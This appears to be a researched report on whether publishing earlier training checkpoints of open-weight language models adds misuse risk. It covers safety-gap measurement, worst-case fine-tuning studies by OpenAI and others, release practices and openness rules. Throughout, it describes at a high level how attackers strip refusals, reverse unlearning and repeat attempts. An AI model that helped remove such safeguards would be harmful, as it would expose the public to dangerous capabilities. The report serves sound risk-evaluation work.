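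The evidence that weight differences carry over within such a family comes from adding them, as Chat Vector, CantoneseLLM v2 and RESTA's repairs did. None of them tried subtracting a difference to weaken a related model's refusals, and safety training may be more entangled with useful abilities in one model than in its sibling.

Sharing an architecture is probably not enough for a weight change from one model to work in another. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) includes a small test with models trained on chess games. The researchers added a weight change from one training run to checkpoints from another run with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. When the king was in check, this raised the probability that models with 64 million weights gave to legal moves by at most 0.002. Weight changes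 from different points in the same run had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.23, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.00 for changes from different runs.

A chess model is very different from a commercial assistant, but the result fits the collapse Zheng and colleagues saw when they combined assistants built on different base models. Even for models built on the same base, it is still conjecture that subtraction would weaken the safeguards and leave a useful model. Subtraction would also matter only if it were easier than suppressing the target's refusals directly.

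### The cases compared

| Case | What the earlier checkpoint or pair gives away | Strength of the evidence | Does withholding the checkpoint help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Knowledge removed from the final model | Strong that the checkpoint has it, but many final models can recover it too | Yes, if the final model has really forgotten |
| Filtering from the start | None of the filtered knowledge | Good for small models and one area of biology | Not for this purpose |
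| Tamper-resistant training | Similar abilities without the protection | Clear in principle, but current protection is weak | Little now, more if the methods improve |
| Helpful-only checkpoint | A capable assistant that complies | Strong argument, little direct measurement | Yes, if the final model refuses and is hard to strip without damage |
| Raw base model | Broad knowledge, but a poor assistant | Good | Usually little |
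| Correction to a released model | Added or deleted text, and the purpose of narrow training | Strong for small or narrow changes, weak for broad ones | No, because the old version is already public |
| Transfer to a related model | A possible way to weaken its safeguards | Indirect within a family, and unfavourable between unrelated models | Possibly, for models built on the same base |

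## How can a developer measure the added risk before release?

To estimate a checkpoint's marginal risk, a developer needs to measure how much dangerous help the model can give and compare the result with a suitable baseline. Developers of open-weight models have often reported refusal rates instead, but those describe the model as released, and anyone who downloads it can change it.

### The safety gap

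Researchers at FAR.AI proposed a measure that allows for such changes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined the safety gap as the difference between a model's dangerous capability once its safeguards are gone and its capability with them intact. Ideally, they would have put realistic dangerous requests to each model and checked the answers against ones from experts. They knew of no benchmark that allowed this, and publishing one could help attackers. So they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

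score = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests

safety gap = score with safeguards removed − score with safeguards intact

The knowledge questions are multiple-choice and cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and they are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. The researchers took the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so refusals couldn't hide the model's knowledge. To measure compliance, they gave the model about 1,100 openly harmful requests and had an AI judge decide whether each answer complied.

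They tested Llama 3 assistants with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The table gives Llama's biology scores before and after fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, calculated from the accuracy and compliance rates in the paper:

| Weights | Score, safeguards intact | Score, safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
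| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Overall, the gap widens as the models get larger. The smallest model answered 57% of the knowledge questions correctly and the largest 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed either figure. With the safeguards intact, four of the five models look about equally safe, so a developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would miss most of the difference between the models.

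The model with 70 billion weights is more dangerous once altered than the one with 8 billion, but its gap is smaller because it complied with 18% of the harmful biology requests even before it was altered. The stripped Qwen models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights scored almost the same, 0.74 and 0.77, but the gap was 0.41 for the smaller and 0.60 for the larger, because the larger one had refused more before it was stripped.

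The safety gap therefore measures how much of a model's danger is masked by its refusals, rather than how dangerous the model is. A model that never refuses has no gap, even if it is dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The score with safeguards removed is more useful for a release decision.

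### How two developers tested their models

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that the model was far from dangerous in that area.

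OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's own "High" danger threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI compared the model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the threshold.

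On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It generally beat the other open models, though often narrowly. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. None of the gpt-oss versions beat o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier, and their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

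Wallace and colleagues list an uneven comparison among the study's limitations. They didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model in the same way, so they compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned as an attacker might with ordinary versions of the other open models. This would tend to overstate the danger of gpt-oss relative to the other models, which is safer than understating it.

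Outsiders could check OpenAI's method better than its conclusion. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, reviewed the experiments under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI told METR that it had set its biology thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the altered model came to them.

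A more recent assessment gave more weight to comparison with other open models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the main question was whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and conducted a fine-tuning study to look for worst-case capabilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add such risk.

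Thinking Machines Lab also asked whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for example because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. The FAR.AI score would not measure this, since two models can have the same knowledge and willingness while one is much easier to use.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that the company tested versions with their refusals suppressed, but it gives no scores for them. In its general benchmark results, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Inkling on most reasoning and coding tests. These results make the conclusion plausible, although general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability.

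### Comparing a checkpoint with the final model

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab were deciding whether to release a whole model. A developer considering an earlier checkpoint has usually settled that question, so the comparison should be with its own final model after someone has removed the safeguards. Using FAR.AI's score, the added risk is

added risk = (accuracy × compliance, checkpoint) − (accuracy × compliance, stripped final model)

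One hypothetical developer used only refusal training to make its final model safer. Another also used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, which its earlier checkpoint still has.

| Final model | Score of earlier checkpoint | Score of stripped final model | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 0.61 × 0.97 = 0.592 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 | 0.022 |
| Unlearned as well | 0.61 × 0.97 = 0.592 | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.307 |

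The same checkpoint adds about 0.02 in the row for the refusal-trained model and 0.31 in the row for the unlearned model. An attacker who has the final refusal-trained model can already get almost everything the checkpoint offers by removing the refusals. Removing refusals from the unlearned model gets it to answer but doesn't restore the knowledge that unlearning removed.

Comparing the checkpoint with the final model as released would give a very different answer. If the refusal-trained model complied with 3% of harmful requests, its score would be 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018, and the checkpoint would seem to add 0.57. But releasing the final model already creates nearly all of that danger. If a score of 0.57 is too dangerous to make public, withholding only the checkpoint isn't enough, and the developer shouldn't release the final model either.

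An added risk of 0.02 is also too small to measure reliably. With 1,000 knowledge questions and 300 harmful requests, the margin of error for this kind of difference is about 0.05 in either direction. The developer could reasonably say it found no substantial added risk, but not that there was no added risk at all. The 0.31 is far outside the margin.

This estimate of the added risk may be too low, because random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, so the unlearned model's 0.30 is close to chance. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1 changes the checkpoint's 0.61 to 0.48 and the unlearned model's 0.30 to 0.07. The added risk is then about 0.40, while for the refusal-trained model it stays at 0.02. The developer should also remove questions that a model can answer through other shortcuts, without knowledge of the subject, as O'Brien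 and colleagues did.

The measured risk depends heavily on how hard the developer tries to defeat its own safeguards. Suppose a half-hearted attempt on the refusal-trained model raised compliance to only 0.60. The stripped score would be 0.36, and the checkpoint would appear to add 0.23, even though a competent attacker would find almost no difference. The developer would then withhold a useful checkpoint from researchers for no good reason.

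The developer also has to try to restore the knowledge removed from the unlearned model. If a little fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.55, the stripped final model would score 0.52 and the added risk would fall from 0.31 to 0.07. The 0.31 estimate is right only if the unlearning withstands attempts to reverse it.

Filtering pretraining data needs the same kind of check. OpenAI had cut some of the model's biology data by about half, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. A checkpoint trained on the full data might therefore have added very little risk, even though its training data would have looked more dangerous.

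To account for other public models, a developer can subtract the score of the stripped final model or the most dangerous model already available, whichever is higher, from the checkpoint's score. If another public model scored 0.49, the checkpoint of the unlearned model would add 0.10 instead of 0.31. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 uses a broadly similar comparison, measuring each candidate against the strongest downloadable model and leading closed ones.

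### What the score leaves out

A model that can answer test questions may still be unable to carry out an attack. In cybersecurity tests described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an outside company, Irregular, found that the Beam model succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios from start to finish. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the score overstates the danger if a model answers dangerous questions less well than closely related harmless ones.

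These errors matter less when a developer compares two checkpoints of the same model, because many of them affect both scores. But they won't cancel out if removing the safeguards damages the final model in ways the questions don't measure. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning left accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions from 80% to 58% in the smallest model and from 97% to 92% in the largest. Suppressing refusals without retraining caused almost no such loss in the models where it worked. A developer should therefore use the least damaging removal method it can find and test both versions on long tasks, where a pre-safety checkpoint's advantage is most likely to appear.

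Trials with people come closer to real misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed them. This kind of trial can show whether a model helps a beginner, which a multiple-choice test can't. But nobody carried out the plans, so the trial couldn't show how many would have worked. Such a trial would also be an expensive way to look for a small difference between two checkpoints.

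Weak testing of the checkpoint makes it look safer than it is. A base model may ramble or ignore the format of a question, and a developer who tests it without further training could mistake this for a lack of knowledge. Even OpenAI, with far more resources than most attackers, may have tested too weakly, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple. Attackers can also make many attempts. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts would be impractical against a monitored live system, but quite feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws.

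The score also doesn't measure the effort needed to get a model. A stripped final model and a helpful-only checkpoint could both score 0.59, even though stripping a model takes some skill and a published checkpoint only has to be downloaded. A developer should therefore check whether people usually post stripped versions of its models, which would also need only a download.

### The rising baseline

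The most serious objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up when many developers use it. Suppose each developer accepts an added risk of up to 0.05 over the best model already public, and five releases in a row add 0.04 each. All five pass, but together they raise the public's access to dangerous capability by 0.20, which no developer would have approved in one step.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when assessing risk. They argue that an airline could hardly justify weaker safety measures by pointing to a competitor with more deaths. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately, since even testing its own model is hard.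 Finally, they argue that risks can add up in ways a comparison misses, for example if someone combines two models with different strengths.

The baseline of public models has already risen considerably. The UK's AISI estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. By the end of September 2026, a newer open model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a complete browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A checkpoint that would have been a major advance over public models when OpenAI tested gpt-oss could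 now easily pass a comparison with them.

One response is to compare models with a fixed point as well, such as the help people could get before modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say which kind of baseline they are using. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But without some absolute limit, no level of danger is enough on its own to rule out a release. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large jump.

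This objection applies much more strongly to final models than to most earlier checkpoints. If a checkpoint adds nothing measurable to a stripped final model that is already public, releasing it doesn't raise the baseline. But a checkpoint from before effective unlearning could raise the baseline a great deal, giving every later developer a more dangerous model to measure against.

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model at the time. Because a release is permanent, others may later use better methods to get more out of the checkpoint than the developer could. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training or the form of release changes, which would include publishing another checkpoint. When the result is uncertain and the possible harm is severe, the fact that a release can't be undone is a good reason to wait.

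## Which checkpoints do developers publish now?

A few developers of open-weight models, mostly universities and nonprofits, publish checkpoints from every stage of training. Many companies publish the base model and the final assistant, while others publish only the assistant.

### Publishing every stage

The practice began as a way to study pretraining. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models with up to 12 billion weights, along with 154 checkpoints of each. Models of different sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers could compare what a small model and a large one had learned by the same point in training. None of the models was an assistant, so they had no safety training to undo.

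Later that year, the open research project LLM360 published 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model with 7 billion weights, together with its data and code. The Allen Institute for AI followed with its first OLMo models in 2024. By that November, when it released OLMo 2, the institute was also publishing its models after each step of post-training, so outsiders could download checkpoints from before and after a model learned to refuse.

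Olmo 3, from November 2025, is the most complete release of this kind. The institute published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the models and use them commercially. What it released depends somewhat on the size of the model:

| | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints during base training | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning model, after each post-training step | Yes | Yes, plus the longer-trained Olmo 3.1 |
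| Assistant that answers directly | Yes | Yes, as part of Olmo 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model | Yes, several versions | No |

The release also includes the training code, the logs and the data for every stage. The pretraining data includes both the mixture used to train the model, about 6 trillion tokens, and the pool of 9 trillion that the developers drew it from. Few outsiders could train on that much text, so the institute added a sample of 150 billion tokens for smaller experiments.

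Ettinger and colleagues give two main reasons for publishing so much. The practical one is that people who want to adapt a model can start from whichever stage suits them, instead of working around everything the developer did afterwards. This can save a lot of money, since the larger reasoning model would have cost about $2.75 million to train at $2 per hour for each chip.

The other reason is that some research goes wrong without the earlier stages. Suppose researchers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics, starting from a model whose training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, the model may be recalling answers instead of learning to reason. Rewards unrelated to correctness could then appear to work as well as rewards for correct answers. To avoid this, the institute trained the versions in the last row of the table on problems it had checked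 against the earlier training data.

Other groups have similar policies. Apertus, a Swiss academic project, released models with 8 and 70 billion weights in September 2025, along with checkpoints from pretraining. Hugging Face released SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, with checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. Marin, a project led from Stanford, works in public during training. Ettinger and colleagues count Marin, Apertus and LLM360's newer 70-billion-weight K2-V2 as fully open, meaning their developers published the data and methods as well as the weights.

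These research projects can produce models that perform well for their size. Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. It did worse on a test of difficult science questions, at 57.5% against 67.3%, and somewhat worse at coding.

### Publishing the base model and the final model

Companies have published very large base models. Meta released one with 405 billion weights in July 2024, as part of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek released one with 671 billion that December, as part of DeepSeek-V3. In 2026, inclusionAI, a Chinese developer linked to the payments company Ant Group, posted Ling-2.6-1T-base, which has about a trillion weights, under the permissive MIT licence.

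Nvidia published base models with its Nemotron Nano 2 family in August 2025, and also released most of the training data. This puts Nvidia between the first two groups, because outsiders can learn a good deal about how it made the models but can't download a checkpoint from partway through pretraining.

Some developers also publish checkpoints they trained from another developer's base model. In January 2025, the Allen Institute published a version of Tülu 3, its post-training recipe, that started from Meta's 405-billion-weight base model. The institute released the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, as well as the final assistant. Every main stage of a very large assistant was then public, even though Meta had never published its own intermediate checkpoints. As with Olmo, the first step of post-training included safety examples, so only the base model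 had no safety post-training.

Alibaba published base models for every size of Qwen 2.5, up to 72 billion weights. For Qwen 3, in April 2025, it published them for most of the smaller models but not for the ones with 32 billion and 235 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion base model is missing. They can compare the finished Qwen 3 assistant of that size with Olmo's, but to compare base models they have to use Qwen 2.5.

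### Publishing only the final model

OpenAI is in this group because it released gpt-oss without its base models, which led to the attempt to recover one. Thinking Machines Lab seems to be in it too. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* list the same two downloads of the lab's 975-billion-weight model. One stores each weight in 16 bits, and the other is a compressed copy that needs 600 gigabytes of memory instead of 2,000.

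The announcement calls both downloads "checkpoints", a common usage that can make a release sound more open than it is. The downloads are two copies of the same finished model, so subtracting one from the other would show what compression changed but nothing about training.

"Base" is ambiguous as well. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) presents the model as a good "base for customization", meaning a model that customers can fine-tune. Inkling had already been through post-training, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense.

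Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model carries its trainers' assumptions and biases, and that open weights let others inspect and revise them. A final model's weights only partly allow this, because people can train a bias away but often can't tell which stage of training it came from.

Alibaba may also have released only the final version of its newest open model. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes an assistant whose reasoning effort users can adjust, and Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) mentions a compressed copy alongside it. Neither article mentions a base model, though Alibaba has said that more open Qwen4 models are coming.

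### The releases compared

The table puts these releases side by side. A dash means that the developer has given no well-known reason for its choice of checkpoints.

| Developer | Model | Date | Weights | Checkpoints published | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Pythia | 2023 | Up to 12 billion | 154 per model, pretraining only | To study how models change during training |
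| Allen Institute | Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Every stage | To let others study or change any stage |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | Sept 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Pretraining, base, final | Transparency |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 3 billion | Every stage | To share the full recipe |
| Allen Institute | Tülu 3 | Jan 2025 | 405 billion | Each post-training step, from Meta's public base model | To share a post-training recipe |
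| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | Base, final | – |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano 2 | Aug 2025 | 9 and 12 billion | Base, final | – |
| inclusionAI | Ling-2.6-1T-base | 2026 | About 1 trillion | Base | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Apr 2025 | 0.6 to 235 billion | Base and final for most, final only for two of the largest | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Dec 2026 | 35 billion | Apparently final only | – |
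| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | 21 and 117 billion | Final only | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion | Apparently final only | To let people customise it |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small | Nov 2026 | 594 billion | None at launch, weights planned a week later | To finish outside safety tests first |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Nov 2026 | 2.4 trillion | None | – |

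Developers who withhold a base model rarely explain why, though those who publish everything usually do. They may be concerned about safety, but they may also want to keep competitors from turning the base model into a rival assistant or learning something about how the final model was trained. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these motives applies.

### Has anyone published a helpful-only checkpoint?

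No major developer appears to publish a helpful-only checkpoint of a current large model, though some make them for testing. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller related model to comply with harmful requests. It found that they gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks, that other open models didn't already give. The company's results suggest that publishing these versions would have added little beyond convenience.

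A few public models resemble checkpoints from before safety training. In 2023, the French company Mistral AI released an assistant with 7 billion weights and said it had no moderation mechanisms. However, the assistant was a finished product rather than a checkpoint. Mistral had largely skipped safety training, and there was no safer version from the same run to compare it with.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is a larger example. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to its 671-billion-weight base model, rewarding correct answers and the right format but not harmlessness. DeepSeek's main reasoning model, R1, went through a later stage of reinforcement learning that did reward harmlessness.

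Comparing R1-Zero with R1 still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because R1-Zero isn't an earlier checkpoint of R1. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 separately. R1-Zero reasoned well, but it tended to mix languages and write answers that were hard to read, which made it a poor assistant.

The Olmo 3 versions trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model are similar, though far smaller. The institute published them only at 7 billion weights. It said it wanted to give researchers a clean starting point for reinforcement learning, and nothing suggests that it kept them small for safety reasons.

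### Do developers withhold more as models get larger?

Whether developers publish a base model is only weakly linked to its size. OpenAI withheld one with 21 billion weights, while inclusionAI published one about 50 times larger. The link can be clearer within a single family. For example, two of the largest Qwen 3 models were released without their base models.

Checkpoints from throughout pretraining are different. Among the recent projects in the table, none that published them had more than 70 billion weights. Cost is part of the explanation, because at 16 bits each weight takes two bytes, so

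storage = number of weights × 2 bytes × number of checkpoints

A hundred checkpoints of the larger Olmo 3 model would take up 6.4 terabytes, and a hundred of Inkling would take up 195 terabytes. Someone has to store them, and researchers who want to compare them have to download and run them. Very few researchers could do this for a model of Inkling's size.

Storage costs can't explain why a developer withholds just one earlier checkpoint, though. Adding a base model to Inkling's release would mean hosting another two terabytes, a trivial expense for a company that can train such a model. Tülu 3 also shows that a research institute can publish several checkpoints of a model with 405 billion weights.

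Size is harder to separate from capability, since larger models are usually more capable. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept its 2.4-trillion-weight model closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Less than three weeks later, the company published the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba may have withheld Qwen4-Max because it was the most capable model, but it also has an obvious commercial reason to keep the weights private, since it sells access to the model for $1.50 per million input tokens.

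Some developers now say that capability affects how they release a model. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires separate approvals for running a model as an online service and for publishing its weights. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's weights at launch but delayed those of its more capable successor. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that customers could use and fine-tune the model on its platform while outside testers finished their work.

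A company can also let outsiders try an intermediate checkpoint without publishing its weights. According to the same announcement, the company let people use early checkpoints of Inkling 2 Small, under the name Fledge-Alpha, in a coding tool before the launch. It wanted to see how well the model coded in real use.

### How developers report on safety

In a survey of ten widely downloaded models, Casper and colleagues covered several ways developers handle the risk of an open release besides choosing which checkpoints to publish. They ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, took the top ten that had released a foundation model that year, and chose each one's most downloaded model. The models were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5.

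For each family, they read the technical report or model card and recorded how much it contained about five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Families that reported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with it | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 |

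The 6 for training data is less impressive than it looks. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 reports contained only one to three sentences on the subject. Some other developers described the data they used for safety training but not the removal of dangerous material before pretraining, which is much harder to undo than safety training.

Gpt-oss was the only model family with tampering tests. Casper and colleagues looked only at what developers disclosed and didn't judge whether any of the safeguards worked.

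They didn't record which checkpoints each developer had published. Seven of the ten families had at least one public base model (a model from before post-training), counting the one DeepSeek had released the month before R1. The exceptions were gpt-oss, Phi-4 and EXAONE Deep. None of the developers of those seven families reported testing what tampering could do to the final model.

At least one company has since improved its reporting. Thinking Machines Lab has described its tampering tests and its plans for releasing models in stages. It has also explained how each stage could help. For example, early access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses, and monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model while the company can still cut them off. But it says it hasn't yet decided what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next.

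### What years of releases show about harm

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, a base model, in 2019, and base models with hundreds of billions of weights have been public since at least 2022. There seems to be no public account of anyone tracing a mass-casualty attack or comparable disaster to one of them.

If the base models already public made it easy for many people to cause spectacular harm, there would probably be some sign of it by now. A developer whose base model is no more capable than these can reasonably take mild reassurance from the lack of such signs.

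But open models in general have caused serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also describe text models that people fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Most of this misuse involved models that someone altered after release, and we can learn little from it about how much an earlier checkpoint would add.

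Investigators can find abusive images and often tell that a computer generated them. Text is much harder to trace. Investigators usually can't tell which model produced a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code, let alone whether it was a published base model or an assistant whose safety training had been removed. People can run open models on their own computers, so the developer has no record of what they do. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month.

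Technical methods can't yet reliably trace a model's origins. Developers can embed a hidden mark in a model, but existing marks can become undetectable when people compress the model, fine-tune it or merge it with another. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle models made by merging several others.

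A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can rule out. Suppose developers have published n base models, each with the same chance p of contributing to a serious incident. Let d be the chance that the public would learn of such an incident and connect it to the model. The probability of a record with no known incidents is then

(1 − pd)ⁿ

With 100 releases, if every incident would come to light (d = 1), this probability falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A clean record would therefore be reasonable evidence that the risk per release is below 3%. If only one incident in five would come to light, the same record is compatible with a risk of nearly 15% per release. Even a 3% risk would be far too high if the incident were a disaster.

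The calculation is also generous because it treats every release as equally risky. Most of the base models in the record are much less capable than the best open models of late 2026. A decade of safe releases of weak models would be little evidence that a strong one is safe to release.

The record is also selective. Developers published these models because they thought the risk was acceptable or hadn't considered it, and they kept others private. If they were at all good at judging risk, the models they withheld were riskier on average than the ones they released.

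There is hardly any record for checkpoints saved just before safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one of the few public models that are large, reason well and were not trained to be harmless. It has been available for almost two years without any widely reported disaster. But it is only one model, it is awkward to use, and people who wanted DeepSeek's abilities without the refusals could use altered copies of R1, which gave more readable answers.

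## What do laws, openness standards and company policies say?

The main openness standards encourage developers to publish intermediate checkpoints but don't require it. Laws and company policies mostly govern the release of "a model" and rarely specify whether a checkpoint from before safety training counts as part of that model or as a new one. This classification can determine whether anyone has to test the checkpoint before it becomes public.

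### Openness standards

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. To meet the definition, a developer must share the model's parameters (its weights and other settings), the code, and detailed information about the training data. It mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what the parameters "might include".

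In an earlier draft, version 0.0.7.1, the Open Source Initiative wrote that the parameters "should include" checkpoints from key stages where applicable. It had changed this to "might include" by version 0.0.8, and it kept that wording in the final text.

The other main standard grades releases by how complete they are. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) has three classes, and the lowest requires the model's architecture, final parameters and light documentation. The paper acknowledges that this is too little for outsiders to reproduce the model or confirm everything the developer claims about it. LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that works on AI, later wrote detailed rules for the framework. Under its *MOF Specification* (2025), trained parameters "MUST" be public, while checkpoints from key intermediate stages "SHOULD" be. In technical standards, "must" conventionally marks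 a requirement and "should" a recommendation that people can set aside for a good reason.

| Standard | Wording on intermediate checkpoints | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative, draft 0.0.7.1 | "should include", where applicable | Expected |
| Open Source Initiative, draft 0.0.8 | "might include" | Example only |
| Open Source Initiative, version 1.0 | "might include" | Example only |
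| LF AI & Data, 2025 specification | "SHOULD be included" | Recommended |

The specification makes the same recommendation for all three classes, so as worded it would let a developer reach the highest class without publishing any intermediate checkpoints. Neither standard defines a "key" stage, so a developer could publish the base model, withhold the last checkpoint before safety training, and still reasonably claim to have followed the recommendation. A developer can therefore withhold a checkpoint for safety reasons and still call its model "open", so it can't cite the standards as its reason for publishing a risky one.

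The Open Source Initiative's definition gives outsiders an indirect way to get earlier checkpoints. It requires enough information about the data and training for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and that person could save checkpoints along the way. But the new system would have different weights, so, like Morris's version of gpt-oss, it couldn't show what the developer's own training changed. Rebuilding a large model would also cost far more than most researchers can afford.

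### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives open-source developers a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and provide information to companies that build on the model. They can skip both if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use it. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption requires developers to publish the weights of the model itself and doesn't mention earlier versions.

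The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The exemption makes sense for ordinary models because publishing weights gives regulators and customers some of the information they would otherwise get from documentation. But publishing weights can't replace the duties that come with systemic risk, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. According to the Act's introductory text, these duties may also be harder to carry out after an open release.

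Whether the duties extend to an earlier checkpoint depends on what counts as one model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards. A base model, a pre-safety checkpoint and the finished assistant would then all be versions of one model. The Act does not cover research on models that are not yet on the market, but a developer that puts a checkpoint online for anyone to download would struggle to rely on that exclusion.

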